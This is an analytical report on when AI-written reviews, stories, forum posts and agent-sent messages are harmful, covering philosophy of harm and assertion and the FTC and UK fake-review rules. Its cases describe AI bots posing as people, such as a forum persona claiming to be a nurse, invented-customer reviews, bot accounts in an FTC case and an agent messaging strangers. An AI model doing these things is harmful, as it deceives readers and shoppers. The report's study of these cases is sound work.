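# When AI-written text and AI-initiated contact online are harmful, and when they are acceptable

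## Seven cases, and the difference between harm, wrong and rule-breaking

AI-written text is text that a language model produced in whole or in part. People use it for product reviews, stories, forum posts and private messages. Some of these uses strike most readers as ordinary and others look like fraud, though the words may hardly differ. For example, "Boils a litre in three minutes, lid is a bit stiff" could come from a kettle owner who asked a model to tidy up her notes, or from a seller who asked the same model to write as a customer. Many people would accept the first use and condemn the second, but they couldn't tell from the sentence alone which one they were reading. Whether a use is acceptable or harmful probably depends on something other than the wording, such as who posted the text or what readers took it to be.

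A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and produces new text in response to a request. It writes a small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, so it can produce a convincing sentence about a kettle's lid even if nobody has ever lifted that lid. An agent is a language model set up to act on its own, for example by browsing websites, posting on them or sending messages. The operator is the person or firm that starts such a system and decides its purpose. The poster is whoever publishes the text, who may not be the operator.

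### The seven cases

1. *The dictated review.* The owner of a kettle tells a model what happened when she used it, and posts the tidied draft.
2. *The signed summary.* A shop has a model condense its buyers' reviews into a short digest, and posts the digest with a label saying that it is AI-written.
3. *The invented buyer.* A model writes a review as a customer who never existed. Everything in the review about the kettle itself happens to be true.
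4. *The labelled story.* A publisher sells a piece of fiction as AI-written.
5. *The story with an invented author.* The same text goes on sale under a made-up human name and biography.
6. *The forum persona.* A bot, meaning an automated account, argues in an online forum as a person with relevant experience. Nobody discloses that it is a bot.
7. *The unrequested message.* An agent writes to a stranger who never asked for contact. The message makes plain that its sender is an AI.

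Some of these cases are nearly identical. The labelled story and the story with an invented author have the same wording apart from the cover, so any moral difference must come from what the cover says. Similarly, the dictated review and the invented buyer's review can give exactly the same facts about the kettle.

Someone who objects to one of the seven cases may mean that it left a person worse off, that it wronged somebody, that it is distasteful, or that it is against the rules. In conversation, people can use "harmful" for all four, but they are different objections, and an argument that proves one may not prove the others.

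### Harm

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as a loss of money, health or reputation. Calling something a setback requires a baseline, usually what would otherwise have happened. On this counterfactual comparison, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to AI, defining the harm of a system's decision as the expected gain in utility had the system taken some default decision instead, with a minimum of zero.

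Suppose a review persuades a shopper to pay £40 for a kettle that works well. If she would otherwise have bought an equally good kettle for £30, the review cost her £10. If she would otherwise have bought an equally good one for £55, it saved her £15. If she would have bought the same kettle after reading some other review, it made no difference to her. The text is the same in each case, so how harmful it was depends on facts about the shopper and the market that nobody could learn from reading it.

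Often nobody could establish those facts either. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, thinks this sort of problem is the rule. According to the LSE abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Wingårdh still calls counterfactual accounts dominant. The worry seems to apply to online reviews, since there may be no fact about which kettle the reader would otherwise have chosen. An estimate across thousands of shoppers might be less vulnerable to this objection than a judgement about one.

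An older difficulty concerns outcomes that would have happened anyway. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and an instant later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the comparison implies, implausibly, that the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) traces this to a problem the philosopher David Lewis found in theories of causation, where an event can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it. The paper therefore defines harm in terms of causation, so that an event harms someone if it causes them to fare worse than some default.

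In the crudest model of the Batman case, Batman dies if he has a heart attack or if a cannonball hits him. Removing the heart attack leaves him dead, because the cannonball still hits him. The standard causal treatment adds one variable for whether he died of the heart attack and another for whether the cannonball killed him. The cannonball did not actually kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore counts as the cause of his death, and so as a harm.

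People who post fake reviews can make the same excuse. A marketing firm posts a false review of a kettle that leaks, and a reader relies on it and buys one. The firm points out that a competing agency would otherwise have posted an equally false review within the hour. The simple comparison then implies that the firm did not harm the reader. Likening the firm to someone who picks the lesser of two evils is a poor defense of that result, because the firm was free to post nothing. The causal definition attributes the harm to the review the reader relied on, which seems right.

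This definition still requires someone to choose a default, which for a shopper might be no review at all or an honest one. In *Harm*, the philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen (2018) calls this the baseline problem and illustrates it with a swimmer who is drowning as a boat comes towards her. A boatman who turns away sets her back if the baseline is the firm ground where people normally stand, but not if it is her position in the water. Neither definition of harm settles which baseline is right, and several of the seven cases will look different depending on which one is used.

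### Wrong

A wrong is a breach of something owed to a person, such as keeping a promise to her or respecting her property. In everyday English, people often don't distinguish harms from wrongs. In *Harm to Others* (1984), one of the most influential books on the subject, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg deliberately combines the two to work out what conduct the criminal law may forbid. As Cohen recounts the argument, "harm" sometimes means setting back someone's interests and sometimes means much the same as a wrong, and only setbacks that are also wrongs should count when deciding whether to use force against someone.

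Feinberg counts a setback as a harm only if it comes from wrongdoing, so he avoids the awkward result of counting losses from fair competition as harms. A professional may lose a tennis competition, or a shopkeeper may go out of business because a rival sells a better product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* grants that these can be terrible events in a person's life, but Feinberg's definition excludes them because they involve no wrongdoing. If harm simply means a setback, they are harms, even though nobody is wronged.

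*The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives different reasons why harms like these wrong nobody. An entrepreneur whom a competitor undercuts has a serious interest in supporting a family. The competitor has that interest too, along with a weighty interest in running her own life, so the entrepreneur's loss cannot give her a duty not to compete. A boxer knocked down in a legal match had a right not to be punched, but waived it. A truthful report that a kettle's lid jams can cost the maker sales, much as competition does.

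An act can also wrong someone without harming them. A neighbour with a spare key lets himself into a house while the owner is at work, reads on the sofa for an hour, and leaves everything as he found it. The owner never learns of the visit, and her day goes no worse than it would have if he had stayed at home. He still wrongs her, because she has a right that he keep out.

*The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* disputes examples of this sort. It argues that if the owner has a right against such trespass, that right must protect some interest of hers, presumably in exclusive control of her property. The visit therefore set back that interest, even if it left the sofa tidy. If the same reasoning applies to all rights, every violation of a right involves a harm.

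Whether the visit harmed the owner then depends largely on what counts as a person's interests, and philosophers have at least three theories of that. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, the visit did not harm her. If it is bad for her when her desires go unfulfilled, even without her knowledge, the visit did harm her, because she wanted her house to herself. A third theory lists things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and control over one's home may or may not be on the list. The same dispute arises with readers. On the desire theory, someone who would mind learning that a reviewer never existed has an interest at stake even before spending any money.

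The problem with counting interests this generously is that an interest in not being trespassed on looks very like the right against trespass under another name, so calling its violation a "harm" adds no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism of Feinberg, that wrongs may account for what his definition explains, leaving harm nearly redundant. It seems better to keep "harm" for setbacks we can describe without mentioning the right in question, such as lost money or time, damage to health or reputation, or a worse purchase. On that usage the neighbour commits a harmless wrong, and it is an open question whether the invented buyer is another.

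Harm and wrong also call for different remedies. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* finds some harm in every violation of a right, but treats the harm and the wrong as independent parts of the violation. Compensation can make up for the harm but leave the wrong unaddressed. An apology might resolve the wrong, but it doesn't compensate for any loss. For example, refunding a customer for a leaking kettle does not answer her complaint that the seller made up the review, and she could make that complaint even if the kettle worked perfectly.

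### Offence, and breaking a rule

Offence is a disagreeable state of mind caused by someone else's conduct. Course material from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes a list of such states that includes disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation, embarrassment and boredom, which do not hurt but which everyone dislikes. A person can be harmed without feeling any of them. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* observes that she may lose money or social standing and feel no resentment because she is unaware of the loss. Similarly, a skilful AI-written fake can harm people without offending anyone if nobody spots it. An openly labelled AI story may also irritate a reader who has only seen it in a shop window and has lost nothing by it.

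Feinberg held that serious offence, like harm, can justify a criminal prohibition. Everyone finds something offensive, so this principle could let the state regulate almost anything, and Feinberg narrowed it. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, the conduct must violate somebody's rights and produce states of mind that people universally dislike. A reader who objects to machine-made prose as such would therefore have to say which of her rights it violates.

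Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, grants Feinberg that being offended can impair a person's liberty much as a nuisance does, but resists his conclusion that offensive conduct may therefore be regulated. Simpson argues that regulation can make people readier to take offence, and so increase the amount of it. If that is right, rules against AI text may add to the number of readers it annoys, which is another reason to be wary of treating annoyance as a measure.

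Rule-breaking differs from harm and wrong because it depends on what some authority has laid down. Legal philosophers have not settled whether people have a reason to obey a law simply because it is the law, and a shopping site's terms can hardly have more authority than the law. Rules also match the wrongs that inspire them only roughly. Patrick Devlin, an English judge who defended the legal enforcement of morality, thought that a moral idea shapes crimes such as theft and fraud, but that the law has to "trim the edges" so that a court can clearly acquit or condemn.

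A review site's ban on all AI-assisted text is easy to state, but it covers both the owner who dictated a truthful review and the seller who made up a customer. The seller's review would still be fabricated on a site without the ban, so the ban cannot be the only reason people object to it. On sites that have the ban, breaking it may be a further reason to object.

### What each case leaves open

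In the dictated review, the facts come from the owner and the phrasing from a model, but models can add details. If the draft mentions a quiet boil that she never described, and she posts it without noticing, is the review still a report of her experience? And if every detail is hers, does a reader have any right to know how the sentences were written?

The signed summary is open about its origin, but it may still be inaccurate. If it left out complaints about a leaking lid, a buyer could lose money even though the label was honest. An open question is what the shop owes to the buyers whose reviews it summarizes and to the people who read the summary instead of the reviews.

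In the case of the invented buyer, the kettle is as good as described. A reader who buys it gets what she expected, and may be better off than if she hadn't read the review. If the review wrongs her, the wrong must concern its source, and we then have to explain why she is entitled to a real customer's review when the information is accurate. An honest rival also loses a sale, and it is not obvious whether this is like losing to a better product or to a cheat.

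Nobody buys a novel as a record of events, so falsehood in the text of the labelled story is not grounds for complaint. The made-up biography in the fifth case may not be excused in the same way, because it is on the jacket, outside the story, and a buyer may pay partly because of it. If she enjoys the book just as much and never finds out, the theories of interests above differ on whether she has lost anything.

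The forum persona may argue well, but other members may also give its argument about night shifts more weight because they think a nurse is making it. One post may change almost nobody's mind, so any harm could come from many posts together, even if no single post does measurable harm.

The sender of the unrequested message does not pose as a person, but the message takes up a stranger's time and attention, and she had no chance to agree to the contact before it arrived. A single message takes a few seconds of her time and perhaps irritates her, which on the definitions above is closer to offence than to harm. But an agent can send twenty messages as easily as one, and twenty can cause the distress of harassment, which people ordinarily count as a mental harm.

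## What a text claims: assertion, testimony and fiction

A novel can contain thousands of false sentences without its author lying to anyone. The usual explanation is that the novelist does not assert them. To assert something is to present it as true, so that others can hold the speaker to it. A lie, on the traditional definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. A story labelled as fiction may be as untrue as an invented customer review, but the story's publisher has not told readers that any of it happened.

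### Assertion and testimony

People often say things without asserting them. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and she understands it, but she isn't telling anyone what the capital of Chad is.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Asserting that it is raining represents the speaker as believing so, and the rest of the sentence denies that she does. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pupil who reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't odd, because reading aloud commits her only to saying what is on the sheet.

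Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may assert something. Some say the claim must be true, others that she must believe it, have good grounds for it, or know it. Suppose a reviewer writes that her kettle boils a litre in three minutes. She has never timed it, but her guess happens to be right. If truth is all that matters, she has done nothing wrong. But a reader who learned that she had guessed would probably feel misled, which suggests that people expect reviewers to have grounds for their claims.

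A speaker also has obligations after asserting something. Listeners expect her to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it is true, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported.

Testimony is assertion that a speaker offers to others as a source of knowledge. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, says that in the central cases of assertion people give their word, and cites a distinction between learning something because a person tells us and learning it by observing that person. Limescale in a second-hand kettle is evidence that its last owner had hard water, but it isn't testimony. A shopper reading a review can't inspect the product, so she depends on what somebody tells her.

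Philosophers hold two main views about why a shopper is justified in believing what a buyer says about a product. Reductionists think she needs independent reasons to trust the speaker, such as a good record among speakers of that kind. Anti-reductionists think she may take a person's word unless she has grounds for doubt. A buyer invented by the seller is a problem on both views. The reductionist's evidence is poor, because the record of real customers tells the shopper little about a customer who doesn't exist. On the anti-reductionist view, the only person whose word she could be taking is the seller, whom she might have trusted less.

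### Two accounts of fiction

In a 1975 essay, *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle argued that a novelist pretends to make assertions. The pretence isn't meant to deceive, because author and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. Searle also held that no feature of the wording makes a text fiction, so a journalist could assert the same sentence that a novelist only pretends to assert.

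Kendall Walton, another American philosopher, objected that a text may be a story even if nobody is pretending. If natural cracks in a rock happened to spell out a tale about three bears, people could read and enjoy it as a story even though it had no author. The labelled AI story may be similar, if a language model cannot pretend. Searle's defenders could reply that the publisher does the pretending, but the text would still seem to be a story if the publisher had never read past the first page.

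Walton's own account, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), compares novels to the props in children's games. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump in the bushes makes it true in the game that a bear is hiding there. A novel's sentences likewise direct readers to imagine certain things, and a text is fiction if that is its function. Since a text can get this function from how people use it, the cracks in the rock and a model's output can both be fiction.

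Non-fiction can also direct readers to imagine things. A good history of Napoleon's retreat from Moscow makes readers picture the snow, and a novelist writing about the retreat may expect them to believe that Napoleon invaded Russia. So an invitation to imagine can't be the only difference between fiction and non-fiction. We also need to ask whether anyone is offering the statements as true, which means we can't define fiction without some notion of assertion.

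### The same paragraph in a novel and on a product page

A paragraph might read, "I bought this kettle in March, after the old one started leaking. It boils a litre in three minutes, though the lid is a bit stiff. I've used it every day since and I'd buy it again."

In a novel, "I" refers to a character, and "this kettle" need not refer to a real kettle. Readers imagine a person with a stiff-lidded kettle and have no reason to complain if no such person exists. The character can lie to other characters without the novelist lying to anyone.

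When the paragraph appears on a product page, "this kettle" is the model on sale and "I" is whoever posted the review. The poster claims to be a real person who bought the kettle in March, has used it every day, found the lid stiff, and would choose it again. They also claim that this model boils a litre in three minutes, which a shopper might use to compare it with others. Posting a review implies further claims, such as that the writer isn't the seller. The novelist makes none of these claims, though the words are identical.

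One way to check is to ask the writer how she timed the boil. A reviewer should give some sort of answer, and if she has none, she should probably take the number out. A novelist could reasonably reply that the question misunderstands the book.

This also answers part of the question left open by the case of the invented buyer. Everything in that review about the kettle is true, but "I bought this kettle in March" and "I've used it every day since" are false. If the seller deleted those two sentences and left only the boiling time and the lid, nothing in the review would be false, and only where it appears would suggest that a customer wrote it. Whether misleading people in this way is as bad as lying to them doesn't depend on who or what chose the words.

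### Who asserts when a model writes?

So far this report has treated the person posting as the one making the claims, but a model may have chosen every word. Philosophers have given at least four answers to the question of who, if anyone, asserts what a model writes.

One view is that the model itself asserts what it writes. Williams and Bayne think this view deserves to be taken seriously, for three reasons. First, training can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences, even if it started out predicting text. Second, models seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking, warning and pretending, and people who complain that a model "hallucinates" assume that it sometimes presents things as facts. Third, a chatbot will often defend, explain or retract what it has said, much as a human speaker would.

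One objection is that a speaker must understand her words, and a text-only model has never seen the things its words refer to, such as a kettle. Another is that she must have beliefs and intentions, so ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand have asserted nothing. On some accounts, she must also form intentions about what her hearer will believe. Butlin and Viebahn, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, add that other people must be able to penalise her for speaking badly. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself when enough users press a button to report errors. It responds to complaints, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and they argue that the same is true of current chatbots.

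Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that most of the 12 models they tested distinguish reading a sentence from asserting it. They gave the models Moore's sentence and asked whether a speaker, Robin, made sense in saying it. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the share changed by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off.

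The researchers then asked each model which sentences a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind a speaker of each sentence could be in. The two sets of answers did not match. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and the researchers conclude that the models recall a rule about the sentence instead of reasoning about the speaker. This is evidence against the idea that models grasp what assertion requires, but it isn't decisive, because many people who assert things well would also give inconsistent answers to questions about Moore's paradox.

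Almotahari gives an ethical argument that current models can't make assertions. Assertion at its best passes on knowledge through cooperation, and a cooperative speaker must have a kind of respect for her hearer, which involves considering the hearer's goals in the conversation and acting accordingly. We owe the same respect to anyone who has it for us. We don't owe it to current models, so they don't have it for us, and therefore they can't be cooperative speakers or make assertions.

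One could reply that a computer's announcement at an airport informs passengers just as well as an employee's. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge differently from a person who gives her word. But the argument probably won't persuade someone who thinks that models might be owed respect, since it relies on the premise that they aren't.

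A different answer is that a person or firm asserts through the model. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words at the shop, but he is responsible for the request. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) similarly argues that AI systems can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. The organisations that deploy them can know the truth and have an interest in deceiving, so complaints should go to them.

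Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat nobody plays the father's part, since no human decided what the model would say. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the model is a mere mouthpiece, the account leaves out how much the model contributes. If it is more like a spokesperson who can choose what to say, it would need the capacities that critics say it lacks. The first objection is much weaker for reviews and forum posts than for chats, because the owner who posts a dictated review has read the draft and chosen to publish it, and so stands behind the words.

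A third answer is that the output is fiction until somebody adopts it. The philosopher of science Quentin Ruyant (2025) argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that people who treat a language model's output as statements about the world make a mistake similar to that of a tourist who tries to use a map of Lisbon in Brussels. The map still represents Lisbon, because norms of use determine what it represents. A language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of writing, which its makers have shaped. If it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for an English word, not for a kind of object in space. The texts it produces are mostly made-up members of that class, but they can become real speech acts when people adopt and use them.

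One reason Ruyant gives is that models process fragments of words, and a fragment such as "ired" from "undesired" doesn't stand for part of anything in the world. This seems weak, since the letters in a handwritten note don't stand for parts of things either, and the note can still be about a kettle. A bigger problem may be that Ruyant's own theory allows makers or established practice to set the norms of use. If firms sell chatbots as sources of information and millions of people use them that way, asking one for facts may stop being misuse.

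Williams and Bayne prefer a fourth answer, that chatbots produce "proto-assertions". A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "zoo!" She has told her parents something, but she may only partly grasp the words, other minds and the rules for making claims. Williams and Bayne see chatbots as partial speakers too, though with different strengths and gaps. They cite an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity along a certain direction and made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that models have something that works a little like belief.

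The main objection is that assertion may not come in degrees. The philosophers Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that it makes sense to say someone has partly promised or partly asserted something. The toddler example makes the graded view fairly plausible to me as a description of how speech develops, but the view gives less guidance about responsibility, because it is unclear what it would mean to hold someone to half an assertion.

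### Is the output "bullshit"?

In 2024 the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, in a sense taken from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the liar hides his attempt to lead us away from the truth, while the bullshitter hides that the truth is of no central interest to him.

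1. To speak with indifference to whether one's words are true is to bullshit.
2. Developers build language models to produce likely, human-sounding text, and not to represent the world accurately.
3. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, its design suggests that it aims to sound convincing.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
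5. So its output is bullshit, even when it happens to be correct.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They suggest more tentatively that models may produce hard bullshit too, if the function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention.

Fisher (2024) questions whether the first premise can apply to a model. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", but it isn't indifferent to the truth of what it says, because it hasn't said anything. If models lack intentions, they may not be speakers either. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without requiring a speaker, as giving a factual answer to a request for facts without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a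 pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a fall in the summer of 1992 with laughing onlookers. A month later, it answered that there was no record of one, though other users could still get invented accounts. Fisher argues that a model that checked its answers would no longer be bullshitting, even if its sources were poor and some answers were false.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but we wouldn't call that bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in the relevant way. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. In the longer journal version, *Has the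 world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) adds that earlier replies, including Fisher's, answered the argument only in part or not on its own terms. Another of those replies, Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea and when it might not be.

The compass comparison works better for *Romeo and Juliet*, which thousands of texts mention, than for a kettle that went on sale last week, which may not appear in any. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) asks a more precise question, which is whether the facts have any way to correct the output. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated test whose logs can expose errors, but little if a model wrote it because such numbers are common in lab reports. Search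 tools and other live checks can add ways to correct the output that a model working from its training alone doesn't have.

This makes the second premise doubtful for a system that looks up a kettle's boiling time before stating it. But a search could correct "I bought this kettle in March" in the invented buyer's review only by showing that the purchase never happened.

Even if the bullshit argument succeeds, it shows less about posted text than it may seem to. If the owner in the dictated review checks each sentence against her memory, the result isn't bullshit, even if the model produced it without regard for the truth. The seller who invents a buyer knows that the buyer doesn't exist, so that part of the review is a lie. If he doesn't know or care how fast the kettle boils, the sentence about boiling time is bullshit, and it would be even if he had typed it himself. Fisher's definition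 may not apply to the model here, because a request to write as a happy customer isn't a request for facts.

### What the poster has claimed, on any of these answers

A parent who coaches a six-year-old to tell a ticket clerk that she is four has deceived the clerk, whether or not the child has fully asserted her age. Similarly, the seller who posts the invented buyer's review can't say that only the model made the claim, whichever of the four answers is right. If models can assert, he has passed on an assertion he knows to be false. If he asserts through the model, the false assertion is his. If the draft was fiction, he adopted it by posting it as a review, and if it was a proto-assertion, he turned it into a full one.

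The same reasoning applies to the draft that mentions a quiet boil the kettle's owner never described. By posting it, she claims that the kettle is quiet, even if she didn't notice the sentence. She has made a claim without grounds and should correct it when somebody points it out, but she hasn't lied, because she didn't mean to say anything false. The rest of the review is still a report of her experience.

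In the signed summary, the shop claims that its buyers said certain things. Labeling it "AI-written" discloses how the shop produced the wording, but the shop is still responsible for whether the buyers said those things.

It is harder to say who asserts what an agent posts if no human reads it first. Suppose the forum persona writes that it has worked nights as a nurse for ten years. Green and Michel discuss a police department that lets an AI system issue fines and endorses the fines in advance. An operator who told the agent to pose as a nurse has arguably done something similar. On Ruyant's view, the post would be a fiction that no one has adopted unless setting the agent to post counts as adopting its texts beforehand. Calling the post a fiction is little help to a reader who believed it. If the operator asked only for persuasive posts and the agent made up the nurse, the operator looks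 careless rather than dishonest. In either case, the reader does not have a nurse's testimony.

### Sincere and performative statements

Developers also need to decide when a model's rules about honesty apply. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies them to sincere assertions. Under it, brainstorming, arguing one side, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying. People often call such statements performative, because both sides know that the model isn't speaking for itself. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users unless the user explicitly instructed otherwise, so a user could ask for a character who tells lies.

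Without some distinction like this, a model could hardly write stories, and people often ask for them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examines more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and finds that over a third involve fiction. Someone who asks for a story and is its only reader is unlikely to mistake it for a report.

But this distinction concerns what the model and its user say to each other. A seller who asks a model to review his kettle as a delighted customer knows that the model has never owned one, so the model doesn't lie to him by writing the review. The shopper who later reads it was not part of that conversation. If the model should refuse, the reason must be a rule against helping people deceive others, rather than a rule against lying to its user.

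### Satire and unmarked fiction

Satirical reviews are an awkward case because they appear on real product pages. "This kettle saved my marriage and has since joined the parish council" is false, but it would be odd to call the writer a liar. She expects readers to see the joke, as Searle's account requires. But she can also make a serious claim. By writing "At last, a kettle that waters the floor as well", she tells shoppers that the kettle leaks, and she misleads them if it doesn't.

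Whether people can recognise a joke review also depends on where they see it. A five-star rating given as a joke counts towards the average like any other, and a shopper who sees only the average can't discount it. An AI summary of the reviews could present as sincere one buyer's claim that the kettle improved her marriage. In that case the reviewer didn't deceive anybody, but the shop should have checked its summary.

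Invented confessions on advice forums are harder cases. Suppose someone has a model write, "I read my sister's diary and found out she doesn't love her fiancé. Should I tell him?" The sister doesn't exist, but the poster doesn't say so, and dozens of people reply with advice.

Saying that the post was fiction all along is a weak defence for the poster, because a private decision to write fiction doesn't suspend the ordinary conventions for readers who don't know about it. If it did, any liar could use the same excuse. A better defence is that regular visitors already assume many of the posts are made up. If nearly everyone read them as stories, they would probably be fiction on Walton's account, even without a label. But the audience on a real forum is likely to be mixed. Some people reply for entertainment, while others may spend half an hour writing to a stranger they think is in trouble.

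The poster could have begun with "Suppose someone read her sister's diary" and received much of the same advice without claiming that it had happened. If she avoided that wording because fewer people would reply, she was relying on readers to believe the story.

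## Product reviews: what makes an AI-written one accurate

Even a short review contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The one that begins "I bought this kettle in March" makes at least five:

1. *The reviewer exists.*
2. *The reviewer used the product.*
3. *This is what happened.* For example, a litre took three minutes to boil.
4. *This is what the reviewer thinks.* She would buy it again.
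5. *The reviewer is independent of the seller.* No sentence in the review mentions this, but shoppers assume it.

Only the first claim is true when a real person praises a kettle they have never taken out of its box. If the reviewer is the seller's brother, but he uses the kettle every day and describes it accurately, only the last claim is false.

### What the US rule covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has a rule on reviews that took effect on 21 October 2024. Its central provision, 16 CFR 465.2, forbids businesses to write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used or otherwise had experience with the product, or what that experience was. These are the first three claims on the list. A separate provision covers independence and requires a manager who reviews her own firm's kettle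 to disclose the connection clearly.

The draft rule was broader and would have banned any review by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would ban satirical reviews, and a different association worried that it would cover endorsements from people who had since died, because they arguably no longer exist. The FTC (2024) was unsure how many satirical reviews would be affected, but accepted that the wording could cover speech that deceives nobody, such as the posts of virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media accounts). It therefore limited all three prohibitions to material misrepresentations, meaning those likely to affect what a shopper decides. A kettle company can presumably still have a cartoon dragon review its kettles, since no reasonable shopper would think the dragon was a customer.

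The FTC also left opinions out. When a trade association asked whether "experience" included them, the agency answered that it meant what happened when the person used the product. FTC staff guidance confirms that 465.2 doesn't apply to a reviewer who says they like a product when they don't. One likely reason is that false opinions are hard to prove. Sales records may show that nobody bought a kettle in March, but only the reviewer knows whether she would buy it again.

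This distinction is hard to maintain. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies, describes a reviewer's experience as "whether the experience was positive or negative", which sounds like an opinion. "The lid is a bit stiff" is part report and part judgement. Paid opinions come under another provision, which prohibits businesses from offering rewards on condition that a review is favourable or unfavourable.

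The rule applies to businesses, and ordinary consumers can't be liable under it for their reviews, even fake ones. People who sell fake reviews as a business can be liable, and so can influencers who lie about having used a product. A shop that merely hosts its customers' reviews has no duty under the rule to investigate them. But a business that buys reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake, for example because they arrived too soon after purchase or described the wrong product. Remarks on general forums such as Reddit don't count as consumer reviews, though they may count as advertising if a firm paid for them.

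Section 465.2 applies whether a person or an AI wrote the review. The FTC cited reports that AI tools make fake reviews easier to write when it argued for the rule, but the prohibition doesn't mention AI. A commenter suggested that a business could get around the rule by having someone dictate a review to a transcriber. The FTC replied that a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review has created it. A business would also break the rule by hiring a real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. FTC staff say the rule has no blanket ban on AI-generated avatars in marketing.

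### Enforcement since December 2025

The FTC prepared warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Until then, it had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In that case, it accused Growth Cave of using testimonials from people who didn't disclose that they worked for the company. Around the time it prepared the letters, the FTC also set aside its order against Rytr, a firm whose AI writing tool could produce reviews.

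The letters mentioned penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review as a separate violation, a seller could owe up to $5.3 million for a hundred reviews from invented buyers. The FTC has said that courts will decide how to count violations and may impose much lower penalties.

In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that the company's website carried several thousand five-star reviews written by employees posing as customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* cites one claiming a twelve-inch growth spurt in six months, and adds that the employees weren't describing their own use of the product. TruHeight also allegedly ran bot accounts that posed as real users and posted software-generated comments. According to Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars*, the complaint treated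 both the employees' reviews and the fake profiles as violations of the rule, where they occurred after it took effect. So the FTC applied the same rule to text typed by people and text produced by software. The final order requires TruHeight and its two principals to pay $750,000.

The next month, the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. They accuse it of creating thousands of online listings for home-repair firms that didn't exist and then reviewing them. The FTC says the company used made-up five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from actual customers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the company also allegedly used pictures of real people to make the reviewers look genuine.

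Other cases are more about whether the reviewer is independent than whether the reviewer exists. In a 2026 settlement with Publishing.com, the FTC alleged that the company hadn't disclosed which reviews came from employees or from relatives of its principals. Retail Consumer Products Law reports that the company also allegedly made some customers' refunds depend on a positive review. Such a customer has used the service, but shoppers would probably read her praise differently if they knew her refund depended on it.

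### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a fake review is one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. Since April 2025 the Act has banned traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and from concealing that someone received an incentive to write a review. It requires more of websites than the US rule does, because businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out.

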